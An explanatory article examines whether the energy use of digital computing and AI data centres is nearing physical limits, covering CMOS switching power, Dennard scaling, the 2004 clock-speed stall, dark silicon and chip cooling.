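# The energy use of digital computing and the claim that it is nearing physical limits

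## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Digital computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A phone or laptop uses little electricity, but data centres, which hold thousands of computers, use a great deal, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) is increasing their demand. Engineers, officials and journalists often add that this growth is close to a physical limit on the power digital computers can draw, the heat they can shed or the work they can do per unit of energy. Research funders and companies routinely cite this claim as a reason to build other kinds of computer, such as machines that compute with light, magnetism or circuits that imitate neurons.

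### The forms the claim takes

A much-repeated version of the claim comes from the 2020 *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, by the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which runs joint research for chip companies, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the industry's trade body in the United States. The report says that "conventional computing is approaching fundamental limits in the energy efficiency". Conventional computing here means, roughly, the silicon processors in today's phones, laptops and servers.

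That sentence is about efficiency, but the page around it is mostly about energy supply. The energy used by general-purpose computing doubles about every three years, by their estimate, while the world's energy production grows by about 2% a year. They also wrote that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is slowing because transistors cannot shrink much further. A limit on size is not itself a limit on energy, but the two are linked because smaller transistors have generally taken less energy to switch.

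The most dramatic form of the claim is that computing will need more energy than the world can produce. *SRC's Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies (MAPT) roadmap* (2024), a presentation of the corporation's later plans, describes demand as "encroaching on global energy production levels". Kaarsberg, Ahmed and colleagues, introducing an efficiency programme of the US Department of Energy, wrote of a "looming crisis in global energy demand for computing". Some writers go much further. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, the main obstacle for AI in the coming decades will be the laws of thermodynamics and the amount of heat the Earth can absorb. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) models demand that outgrows the planet's energy supply and then draws on the energy of stars. Steady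 exponential growth eventually exceeds any fixed supply, so the argument depends on the growth rates, which are inputs to the model.

Another form of the claim is that chips will soon produce more heat than cooling can remove. Myers (2025), of the Belgian chip research centre imec, warned that traditional cooling may no longer suffice for future chips, and the engineers' society IEEE (2025) promoted a magazine issue on the subject by saying that heat "has emerged as a critical problem". The problem is old, however. At a webinar on the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), a speaker agreed that managing heat was critical, especially as chips become three-dimensional, but added that it "is not really a new issue".

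The remaining form of the claim, the one in the 2020 quotation, is that silicon is close to the most computing it can do per unit of energy. In *The physics of novel computation*, a 2026 *Physics World* article, Perkowitz wrote that progress in general computation is "approaching saturation because of fundamental limits". Kaarsberg and Shankar (2024), in *Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades Research and Development Roadmap*, written for the Department of Energy, said that efficiency used to double every two years or faster, but that the doubling had already begun to slow markedly by 2005 as it reached "certain physical limits". Their roadmap aims to improve efficiency another 1,000-fold in two decades, so they evidently do not think the limits reached around 2005 rule out further gains.

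The phrase "physical limit" has several meanings here, and the word "law" adds to the confusion. Moore's law describes what chipmakers managed to do for some decades. An MIT Technology Review article, summarised in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), made the point that such laws are observations about engineered systems, and that their slowing is different from reaching a limit set by fundamental physics.

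Many of the people who make the claim also offer a remedy. The 2020 report asked for an additional $3.4 billion a year in federal research money, including $750 million to find new ways of computing. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) calls power consumption "a central bottleneck" and has at least one author at Normal Computing, a company that works on the thermodynamic computers the paper discusses. According to China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026), Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist warned that Nvidia and other Western firms were nearing insurmountable physical limits, at an appearance that also promoted Huawei's own approach. These people know the technology well and can be right, but their stake in a remedy gives them little reason to separate one limit from another.

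### Power and energy

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and its unit, the watt, is one joule per second. A chip that draws 700 watts (700 W) therefore uses 700 joules every second.

Electricity companies measure energy in units larger than the joule. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a 1,000 W device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a thousand kilowatt-hours, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a million, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion. The electricity use of countries and industries is usually given in terawatt-hours. Since a year has 8,760 hours, one terawatt-hour a year is a steady draw of about 114 megawatts.

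News reports often mix up power and energy. A "100-megawatt data centre" is a building that can draw up to 100 megawatts at once. It would use 876 GWh in a year if it ran at full power throughout, but it might use half that. Perkowitz expects data centres worldwide to use 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, which he converts to an average load of roughly 100 gigawatts (114 before rounding). Someone planning power stations and cables needs to know the highest power that customers will draw at one moment, which is always above the average.

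### From the transistor to the data centre

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its contacts, the gate, opens a path for current between two others. In binary computing, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, the higher "on" voltage represents a 1 and the lower "off" voltage a 0. A few transistors wired together can compute a logical function, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1", and enough of these circuits together can do arithmetic.

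A chip is a small, thin piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. The Nvidia H100 is a useful example because Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) worked through its specifications in detail in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. It has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so they are about 100 nanometres apart. Its clock, the signal that keeps the circuits in step, ticks 1.83 billion times a second, and on a typical chip about a tenth of the transistors switch at each tick. The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, the models behind current AI. This arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers. Most accelerators, including the H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images.

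The heat comes from switching. Nearly all digital chips use a circuit technology called CMOS, in which paired transistors charge and discharge small capacitances in the gates of other transistors and the wires that lead to them. To charge a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V*, the power supply delivers an energy of *CV*². Half of this immediately turns to heat in the resistance that the current passes through. The other half, ½*CV*², stays on the capacitance until the circuit switches again and drains it to ground, where it also turns to heat. Circuits that recover part of the stored energy are possible in principle, but Ho and colleagues leave them out of their analysis because ordinary chips do not work that way. Some power also leaks through transistors that are nominally off, and this becomes heat too.

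Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. A crane leaves some of its energy in the load it lifts, but the result of a computation is a pattern of voltages, or of magnetised spots on a disk, that holds only a minute amount of energy. A little power leaves a data centre as light in optical fibres or as air moved by the fans, and that also turns to heat a bit further away. Engineers can therefore treat the electricity that goes into a chip and the heat that comes out of it as equal.

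A server is a computer that does work for users elsewhere. It contains several chips, memory, network connections, power supplies and usually fans. Servers for AI commonly hold eight accelerators. A rack is a cabinet, often about two metres tall, that holds servers stacked one above another. A data centre is a building full of racks and the equipment that powers and cools them. Perkowitz puts the number of general data centres worldwide at about 12,000. Training one of the largest language models (computing its parameters from data) can take up to 100,000 GPUs and tens to hundreds of megawatts.

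Electricity enters the building at high voltage and passes through transformers, backup batteries, the servers' power supplies and finally regulators next to the chip, which bring it down to about one volt. Each step loses a little energy as heat. At one volt, a 700 W chip needs a current of about 700 amperes, several times what a whole house normally draws, so delivering the power is an engineering problem of its own. Heat from the silicon passes into a block of metal, then into air or liquid, and out of the building.

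### Measures of efficiency and use

The basic unit of work in AI computing is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format that allows fractions and a wide range of sizes. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. FLOP per joule measures energy efficiency. The H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at 700 W, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule.

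That figure is for 16-bit numbers (FP16), and any figure for FLOP per joule needs to state the number format. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an ideal 4-bit operation (FP4) uses about a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. A chip can look sixteen times more efficient than an older one because its maker quotes the shorter format.

Thermal design power (TDP) is the heat output, in watts, that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. For the H100 it is 700 W. People often treat TDP as the chip's power consumption, which is a fair approximation for an accelerator under heavy load but too high for one that is idle half the day.

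Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum computing rate that it delivers, averaged over time. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and they still draw power while they wait. If an H100 delivered 40% of its maximum rate and still drew 700 W, it would achieve about 0.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule. In practice its power draw would also fall, but proportionally less than its output. Some operators use "utilisation" to mean the share of hours in which a chip is busy at all, which gives a higher percentage.

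Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the data centre uses another 0.2 joules for cooling, power conversion and lighting for every joule that goes to the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. PUE does not measure how efficiently the computers use their share. Fans inside the servers count as computing equipment, so a wasteful fan lowers the PUE and makes the data centre look more efficient.

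Take one 700 W accelerator that runs at its TDP all year. It uses 700 W × 8,760 hours, or about 6.1 MWh. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 the total is about 7.4 MWh. The same sum for larger groups, counting only the accelerators and not the rest of the server, gives:

| Accelerators | Power at TDP | Energy in a year | With a PUE of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 W | 6.1 MWh | 7.4 MWh |
| 8 (one server) | 5.6 kW | 49 MWh | 59 MWh |
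| 32 (a rack of four servers) | 22.4 kW | 196 MWh | 235 MWh |
| 100,000 (a very large training run) | 70 MW | 613 GWh | 736 GWh |

Ho and colleagues estimated that five years of electricity for an H100 chip would cost about $3,000 at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industry paid in 2023, compared with $30,000 for the chip.

### Four separate limits

These quantities fit together in one line:

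power = (operations per second ÷ FLOP per joule) × PUE

The operations in this equation are those the chips actually perform, and FLOP per joule is the efficiency they achieve at that rate, counting the energy used by the rest of the server. Power can rise even while each operation uses less energy, because people want more computing. Perkowitz describes this happening in recent decades, when efficiency improved greatly but the volume of computation grew faster. Rising electricity use alone is therefore not evidence that silicon has stopped improving. Four limits bear on the equation, two on efficiency and two on power.

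The *thermodynamic floor* is the least energy that physics allows for a computing step. Its best-known form is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released when a computer erases one bit, which is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at room temperature. The limit is the same for every material, so if a device reached it, no new device could erase a bit with less heat at the same temperature.

The *practical floor for CMOS* is higher than the Landauer limit. A transistor needs enough voltage to switch reliably and quickly, and the capacitance of its wires does not shrink much, so real circuits would stop improving well before they reached that limit. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), which describes a chip for robots, calls Landauer's limit the ultimate floor but uses the switching energy of transistors as the more realistic baseline. The level of the practical floor depends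 on which chips count as CMOS. Ho and colleagues include only digital chips that represent bits by electric charge, throw away the energy of each switch and keep memory separate from logic, which excludes optical, analogue and in-memory computing. Once such chips reached the floor, each new generation would do no more FLOP per joule than the last, however much its makers spent, though other kinds of computer might still improve.

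*Heat removal* limits power in a given space. The relevant quantities are heat flux, which is the watts leaving each square centimetre of a surface, and the temperature the silicon can stand, which is around 100 °C for most processors. Efficiency matters only indirectly, because a very efficient chip can still overheat if its makers pack in enough transistors and run them fast enough. A chip that reached this limit would have to run slower or leave part of its circuitry switched off, because no affordable cooling system could keep it from overheating. Its owner could still pay for more chips and spread the work over them.

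*Electricity supply* limits the total power that computers can use, and a single town can reach this limit long before the world does. The limit depends on power stations, transmission lines and the time it takes to build them, and the only property of a chip that matters is how much power it draws. If the limit were reached, finished computers would stand idle for lack of power, or electricity would become so expensive that companies stopped adding computers. The 2020 interim report includes a scenario like the second, in which market forces halt the growth of the world's computing capacity and its energy use levels off. The planet's heat budget, which worries Zhu and Zhu, also belongs here. Although they invoke thermodynamics, their argument depends on the total energy people use, not on the minimum energy a single operation needs.

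## Why chips heat up and why clock speeds stopped rising

Charging a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V* and then draining it turns an energy of *CV*² into heat. A chip does this in many places at once, billions of times a second, so its power is a matter of counting. Let *C* now stand for the capacitance of all the gates and wires on the chip, *f* for the clock frequency, and *a* for the share of that capacitance that charges in an average tick. The power spent on switching, known as dynamic power, is then

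*P* = *a* · *C* · *V*² · *f*

If the H100 runs at one volt and a tenth of its circuitry switches in each of its 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, a power of 700 W implies a total capacitance of about 4 microfarads. A single small capacitor can provide that much, but on the chip it is spread over all the transistors and their wires. Voltage matters most of the four factors because it is squared in the formula. Halving the voltage cuts the power to a quarter, while halving any other factor cuts the power in half.

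The formula leaves out leakage, which for a long time was negligible in CMOS. CMOS was attractive in the 1980s because its gates draw almost no power while their output stays the same, whereas the older nMOS and bipolar circuits drew power continuously. By the early 1980s one Hewlett-Packard processor was giving off more than 7 W, which was very high for the time, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Chipmakers escaped this earlier power crisis by moving to CMOS, which cut power by a factor of over 30 according to the council and roughly 10 according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005) by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues.

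### What a faster clock costs

A faster clock raises power in proportion if nothing else changes, but usually the voltage has to go up as well. Between two ticks, each gate has to finish charging the gates and wires that it drives. The current it has for this depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. A higher supply voltage gives more current, so the charging finishes sooner and the clock can tick faster. Henkel, Khdr and colleagues, in *New Trends in Dark Silicon* (2015), used this relation for the highest stable frequency at a given supply voltage:

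*f* = *m* · (*V* − *V*<sub>t</sub>)² / *V*

Here *V*<sub>t</sub> is the threshold voltage and *m* is a constant fitted to the technology. When *V* is several times *V*<sub>t</sub>, the right-hand side is nearly proportional to *V*. Voltage then has to rise almost in proportion to frequency, and since dynamic power is proportional to *V*² · *f*, it rises roughly with the cube of frequency.

Power is proportional to the square of voltage times frequency, so lowering both together cuts a chip's power more than its speed. In a chip with one core, or complete processor, lowering both by 20% reduces power to 0.8² × 0.8, or about 51%, of the original, while the core still does 80% of the work. Two such cores draw about 102% of the original power and together do 1.6 times the work.

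The cubic relationship between power and frequency is an approximation, and it slightly overstates the benefit of replacing one fast core with two slower ones. For chips of the 22-nanometre generation, Henkel and colleagues set *m* at 3.7 (with frequency in gigahertz) and the threshold voltage at 0.178 V. With those values, a core that runs at 2.5 GHz on 1 V needs 0.86 V to run at 2 GHz, where it draws 59% as much power. Two of these slower cores would draw 18% more power than the single fast core but do 60% more work, which is still a good trade.

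In measurements on whole computers, power rises less steeply with clock speed than a cube law predicts. Tom's Hardware's *Overclocking Core 2 Duo* describes running an Intel processor at 4.26 GHz, 28% above its rated 3.33 GHz, which required a higher voltage. Peak power rose by about half, from 134 W to 200 W, whereas a strict cube law would have doubled it. Presumably some of the measured power did not depend on the processor's clock.

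Making a processor faster through a more elaborate design also increases the energy used per instruction. The National Research Council's committee compared Intel's i486, introduced in 1989, with the Pentium 4 of the early 2000s, after adjusting for better manufacturing. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times faster but used 23 times the power, so each instruction took about 4 times the energy. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that, for a simple 90-nanometre circuit, a small increase in speed takes about 60 times as much extra energy at a supply voltage of 1 V as at 0.55 V.

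Two slow cores can replace a fast one only if the work can be split between them. If each step needs the result of the previous one, a second core doesn't make the program faster. Even when the work splits easily, the chip uses some energy to distribute the data and collect the results.

### Dennard scaling

For about three decades, manufacturers could raise clock speeds and add transistors with less extra heat than these changes would otherwise have produced, because each generation of transistors was smaller and needed less voltage. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out this rule, which engineers call Dennard scaling, in a 1974 paper.

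When every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor *k*, typically about 1.4 from one generation to the next, *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same space. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulator between the charged surfaces. Area falls by *k*² and thickness by *k*, so capacitance falls by *k*. If the voltage also falls by *k*, the electric field inside the transistor stays the same, and the transistor still works but switches *k* times faster. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) multiplies these factors to get the power per unit of area, as shown in the middle column of the table. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the voltage held fixed.

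| Quantity | Voltage falls by *k* | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | *k*² | *k*² |
| Capacitance of each | 1/*k* | 1/*k* |
| Clock frequency | *k* | *k* |
| Voltage squared | 1/*k*² | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | *k*² |

With *k* = 1.4, a generation of Dennard scaling doubles the number of transistors on a chip and makes them 40% faster, so the chip can do up to 2.8 times as much computing without getting hotter. If the voltage stays fixed, the chip needs twice the power after one generation and eight times the power after three. Its maker can avoid the doubling by running only half of the chip, at the 40% higher clock speed, but computing then increases by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.8.

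The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post on the subject, argues that the growth in transistor numbers could not have lasted for decades without this rule, because the added heat would eventually have melted the chips. Chipmakers did not follow it closely, though. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s they kept the supply at 5 V so that new chips would work with existing equipment. The saving from CMOS was large enough to hide the cost. After that, by the reckoning of Horowitz and colleagues, the voltage fell at roughly 10 V per micrometre of feature size, until it reached about 1.3 V in the 130-nanometre generation. (Such figures once gave the size of a chip's smallest features. For recent generations they are little more than names.)

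Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold even while the voltage was falling, mainly because designers doubled the clock speed in each generation instead of raising it by the 40% the rule allows. They did this with deeper pipelines. A pipeline divides the handling of an instruction into stages, like an assembly line, and shorter stages allow more clock ticks per second. At the end of the 1980s, one tick lasted as long as 60 to 90 delays of a standard logic gate. By 2003 and 2004, it lasted 12 to 25.

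### Why the voltage stopped falling

Lowering the supply voltage without losing speed requires lowering the threshold voltage too, which makes transistors leak more current when they are off. An energy barrier holds back the electrons in a transistor that is off, and the threshold voltage sets the barrier's height. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises, on a scale set by the thermal voltage *kT*/*q*, where *k* is now Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *q* the charge of an electron. The thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts (mV) at room temperature.

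An exponential with that scale falls tenfold every 26 × ln 10, or 60 mV. No ordinary transistor does better at room temperature. Because the gate does not control the barrier perfectly, the National Research Council's committee multiplied this figure by about 1.3, giving 78 mV. A working chip is also hotter than the room. At 100 °C the figure is about 96 mV, close to the committee's rule of thumb that leakage rises tenfold for each 100 mV reduction in threshold voltage.

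Threshold voltages used to be around 800 mV, which kept leakage negligible. Designers could lower them for years with little effect on power, because even ten times as much leakage was still negligible. Further reductions then quickly made leakage a problem. With the committee's figures, an illustrative chip with a 1 V supply and 80 billion transistors, each a tenth of a micrometre wide and half of them off at any moment, would lose about 4 W to leakage at a threshold of 300 mV, 40 W at 200 mV and 400 W at 100 mV.

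Lowering only the supply voltage does not avoid this problem, because the current that drives each switch shrinks and the circuit slows down. Designers therefore have to balance the supply and threshold voltages. Total power for a given speed is lowest when leakage is about 30% of dynamic power, so much of the leakage in a fast chip is deliberate. Horowitz and colleagues found this minimum very flat, and leakage anywhere from 20% to 100% of dynamic power raises energy use by less than 10%.

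The need to limit leakage began to keep voltages from falling as fast as before at roughly the 130-nanometre generation, and by 90 nanometres leakage was affecting the power use of whole chips. Under the old rule of 10 V per micrometre, chips of the 22-nanometre generation would have run at about 0.2 V, but they ran at around 1 V.

The insulating layer under the gate also reached a limit at about the same time. It had to get thinner as the rest of the transistor shrank, and by 2004 the thinnest parts of a transistor were five or six layers of atoms thick, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), a digest of a New York Times report. Electrons tunnelled through the insulator. A few years later, insulators made of a different material, which can be thicker for the same capacitance, relieved that problem, but no change of insulator can lower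 the thermal voltage.

The industry had anticipated these problems. Dennard and his colleagues mentioned leakage in 1974. A contributor to the forum discussion *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points to a 1995 paper in which Dennard, Davari and Shahidi included a subsection on the "nonscalability of the threshold voltage" and expected little trouble before 2004.

Like the Landauer limit, this obstacle comes from thermal physics, but it is separate and much narrower. It applies to any switch that controls a current by raising and lowering an energy barrier, and the committee noted that this includes transistors made of nanotubes or graphene. A switch that works on another principle could avoid it. A colder chip could too, because the thermal voltage falls with temperature, but refrigeration usually uses more energy than it saves.

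### The stall of 2004

Intel's processors for personal computers ran at 5 MHz in 1979 and at 3.8 GHz in 2004, more than 750 times as fast. Within a few months, the company stopped pursuing higher clock speeds. On 7 May 2004, Burt reported in *Intels Dual-Core Chips Bump Next-Gen Pentium 4, Xeon* (2004) that Intel was cancelling Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a server chip of the same design, and would bring forward its dual-core chips by 12 to 18 months. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to continued difficulty in making high-frequency processors at 90 nanometres and to the power they used.

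In July 2004 Intel postponed a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4, and in October it cancelled that version, leaving the Pentium 4 with a top speed of 3.8 GHz (Hachman, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*, 2004). A marketing manager told Tom's Hardware that Intel could have reached 4 GHz, but that the extra performance eventually stopped being worth the extra power (*Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores*). The same article mentions manufacturing problems with the 4 GHz chip, so power may not have been the whole reason. The Core 2 processors that replaced the Pentium 4 in 2006 ran at under 3 GHz but performed better.

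The Pentium 4's power problem came from its extreme design as well as from the end of Dennard scaling. In a talk titled *Is Dark Silicon Useful?*, Taylor (2012) traced the growth of Intel's pipelines from 12 stages in the Pentium III to 20 in the first Pentium 4 and 31 in its last major version. In 2002, researchers at three companies had independently argued for pipelines of between 22 and 60 stages. Most of the industry blamed these designs for the power problem, and going back to simpler ones did bring relief. Taylor argued that this relief could come only once, while the fixed voltage would keep adding to the problem in every later generation.

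Clock speeds hardly rose between 2004 and 2014. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares the Pentium 4 570J of 2004 with the Core i7-4790K of 2014. The newer chip had about 1.4 billion transistors, up from 125 million, but its clock was only marginally faster. Its thermal design power was 88 W, down from 115 W. The industry had once expected clock speeds of around 30 GHz by 2010. Desktop processors can now reach about 6 GHz, but only for short periods and on a few cores.

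These two chips also allow a rough estimate of how much of the expected gain was lost. Power per transistor fell about 15-fold between them at nearly the same clock speed. Full Dennard scaling from 90 to 22 nanometres would have cut the switching energy about 70-fold, while shrinking the transistors at a fixed voltage would have cut it about 4-fold. The comparison is imprecise because the newer chip has a larger share of its transistors in memory, which switches less often. Transistors still became more efficient after 2004, but more slowly than before.

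### What chipmakers did instead

Having several slower cores was the immediate answer, and it suited the way cores behave as they grow. By a rule of thumb at Intel, doubling the transistors in one core makes it only about 50% faster, whereas two cores can in principle do twice the work. With the voltage fixed, though, the number of cores a chip can run does not double with each generation. Taylor worked through the step from 65 to 32 nanometres, which halves every dimension and quadruples the area available. A chip that held four cores at 1.8 GHz now has room for sixteen, but on the old power budget it can run only one of these combinations:

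| Cores running | Clock | Cores switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 GHz | 12 |
| 8 | 1.8 GHz | 8 |
| 16 | 0.9 GHz | 0 |

All three options do twice as much total work as the old chip, where Dennard scaling would have given eight times as much. Makers of ordinary processors chose something like the middle row and used much of the remaining area for memory and other parts that switch less. Taylor suggested that graphics processors might end up nearer the bottom row. Cores in the slowest option, at 0.9 GHz, can also run at a lower voltage, an advantage the table leaves out.

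Processors also began to adjust their own voltage and frequency continually. Early laptops had two settings, one for battery and one for mains power. Later processors raise the clock speed of one core when the others are idle or the chip is cool, and slow down when the chip heats up. Circuits called power gates cut power to idle sections, which stops most of their leakage. Taylor gave the example of a 2012 phone processor that depended on such control because it could run at full speed for only about ten seconds before it had to slow down.

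Manufacturers also changed the shape of the transistor. In a FinFET, which Intel brought into mass production at 22 nanometres, the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it. The gate then controls the barrier better, which brings the leakage slope closer to the ideal 60 mV. If the correction factor fell from 1.3 to 1, a threshold of 300 mV could drop to about 230 mV without increasing leakage. This gain is available only once, because the factor can't fall below 1. Taylor listed FinFETs among the one-time improvements, along with better gate insulators and stacked chips. The newest transistors, with the gate on all four sides, provide the rest of the same gain.

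Specialised circuits offered far larger efficiency gains. An ordinary processor uses most of its energy fetching and decoding instructions and moving numbers in and out of storage, and a circuit built for one task can skip nearly all of that. Taylor's group designed small circuits for the most heavily used parts of common programs and estimated that they would use 8 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, against 91 for a simple general-purpose core. The National Research Council's committee compared older chips built on similar manufacturing technology and found that fully specialised ones were roughly a thousand times as efficient as general-purpose processors. It also cited an estimate that a supercomputer dedicated to climate models would draw 2.5 MW with custom chips and 179 MW with ordinary ones.

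The committee objected to specialised chips because designing one cost $20 million to $50 million, which only a product with very large sales could repay. Neural networks later created enough demand to justify that cost, which led to AI accelerators.

### The dark silicon forecast

If a chip can no longer power all of its transistors at once, part of it, called dark silicon, has to stay switched off. The best-known forecast of how large that part would become dates from 2011, and Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues later described it in *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013). They predicted that about a fifth of a chip would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8 nanometres, a process they expected in 2018.

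They reached this result by combining three models. First, they used measurements of 20 Intel and AMD 45-nanometre processors to plot the least power and area that a core needs for a given speed. They then projected how these cores would scale down to 8 nanometres, using the industry's roadmap as an optimistic case and a more cautious projection by the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar. Finally, they modelled chips built from the smaller cores in eight different arrangements and calculated how fast each would run 12 test programs, with the cores limited to 125 W and 111 square millimetres. For each program they found the fastest design and counted any area it left unused as dark.

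On the roadmap's figures, a core shrunk from 45 to 8 nanometres would use 88% less power, but its area would halve five times, so 32 times as many would fit. A chip full of them would need nearly four times the power budget, or more than eight times on Borkar's figures. The search avoided part of this increase by selecting smaller cores that used less power. Over ten years, the best designs would become 7.9 times faster in the optimistic case and 3.7 times faster in the cautious one, compared with 32 times if performance doubled every generation.

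Power limits caused only some of the dark area in this study, and the programs had no use for much of it. Even with a power budget of 500 W, 8 of the 12 programs sped up by no more than 10 times, because too much of their work had to happen in sequence. In the optimistic case the ideal chip had 442 cores, but 35 of them gave 90% of the benefit.

Other researchers soon objected to the forecast. *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar, 2011) argued that designers should lower the frequency and keep every core running, which the cube rule supports. Henkel and colleagues argued that the forecast should have limited temperature instead of power, and that it took too little account of running cores more slowly. In their simulations of a 100-core, 16-nanometre chip, the program that drew the most power left 37% of the cores dark under a 220 W budget and 46%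 under 185 W. Replacing the budget with a temperature limit of 80 °C reduced the dark area by about a third on average. They also wrote that the 2011 forecast had predicted that more than half of a 22-nanometre chip would be dark, which had plainly not happened, but the forecast's figure for that generation was 21%.

In the projections that Henkel and colleagues used, the voltage still falls by about a quarter between 22 and 8 nanometres. Their figures imply that power per unit of area at full clock speed doubles over those three generations. If the voltage stayed fixed and their other figures were unchanged, power per unit of area would rise nearly fourfold. The severity of dark silicon therefore depends heavily on how much further the voltage can fall.

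Current accelerators don't fit most of the forecast's assumptions. Nvidia's H100 belongs to a generation beyond 8 nanometres, but it has a power limit of 700 W and an area of 814 square millimetres, while the forecast assumed 125 W and 111 square millimetres. Averaged over the whole chip, the H100 uses at most 86 W per square centimetre, compared with the 113 W the forecast allowed its cores. Its clock runs at less than half the speed of the 2004 Pentium 4's. Neural network arithmetic splits into thousands of identical pieces, so the limited parallelism that held back 8 of the forecast's 12 test programs hardly applies.

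Much of an accelerator is still idle at any moment, largely by design. The H100 has video decoders and circuits for 64-bit arithmetic that most AI work doesn't use. Designers can include them because switched-off circuits use almost no power.

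## Removing heat from chips and racks

An H100 produces its heat in a layer of transistors less than a micrometre thick, and that heat has to reach the air outside the building. Accelerators are usually mounted face down, so most of the heat travels up through the back of the silicon, which is less than a millimetre thick. It then crosses a thermal interface material, a thin layer of paste or solder that fills the gaps between the chip and the part above it. On many chips that part is a metal lid, with a second layer of paste on top. The heat then enters either a heat sink (metal fins with air blowing through them) or a cold plate (a metal block with liquid running through channels in it). The air or liquid carries the heat to a heat exchanger, and from there it goes outdoors.

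### Thermal resistance

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so every step on this path needs a temperature difference, which grows in proportion to the power. Engineers express the relation as a thermal resistance, *R*, in degrees Celsius per watt:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × *R*

The thermal resistances of successive layers add up. Suppose air enters a heat sink at 35 °C and the whole path from an H100's transistors to that air has a resistance of 0.07 °C per watt. At 700 W, the chip then runs at 35 + 700 × 0.07 = 84 °C.

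Rubin, which Nvidia lists as in full production and shipping, is the highest-power GPU on sale in late 2026. A June 2026 Nvidia datasheet assumes 1,800 W per GPU in a four-GPU system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* reports 2,300 W, citing a bank's analysts. Nvidia designed its Rubin racks for water that arrives at 45 °C. With water at that temperature and the H100's thermal resistance of 0.07 °C per watt, a 2,300 W chip would reach 206 °C. To stay at 100 °C, it would need a resistance of no more than (100 − 45) ÷ 2,300, or 0.024 °C per watt.

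| | H100 | Rubin at 1,800 W | Rubin at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the compute silicon | 8.1 cm² | about 17 cm² | about 17 cm² |
| Heat flux | 86 W/cm² | 105 W/cm² | 134 W/cm² |
| Coolant at the inlet | air, 35 °C | water, 45 °C | water, 45 °C |
| Highest resistance that keeps the chip at 100 °C | 0.093 °C/W | 0.031 °C/W | 0.024 °C/W |

Rubin draws up to 3.3 times the power of an H100, but its heat flux is only about 1.6 times as high because it has twice as much silicon. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* describes its two compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) as reticle-limited, meaning each is about as large as a chipmaker's printing equipment can expose at once, roughly 8.6 cm². The table somewhat overstates the flux because the memory beside the dies uses part of the power. According to SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, it was not feasible for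 the Rubin CPX, a related chip with one compute die, to exceed 100 W/cm².

### Hot spots, leakage and wear

These are averages over the whole chip, and the arithmetic circuits run hotter than the rest. One overheated core is enough to make a processor slow down. *Efficient Chip-cooling using Embedded Biomimetic Microfluidics* (van Erp, Fahrni and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an earlier experiment on an Intel desktop processor, in which water flowed past identical pins etched across the back of the chip. The thermal resistance was an excellent 0.20 °C per watt based on the average core temperature, but 0.45 °C per watt based on the hottest core. At 200 W, the cores would average 40 °C above the water temperature, while the hottest would be 90 °C above it. This was partly because the water had warmed by the time it reached the cores near the outlet.

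The first problem with high temperature is that it raises leakage. A transistor that is off leaks about five times as much at 100 °C as at room temperature, assuming a threshold voltage of 300 mV and the leakage slopes that the National Research Council's committee used. The extra leakage heats the chip further. If the cooling is poor enough, this feedback keeps raising the temperature until the chip has to slow down or shut off.

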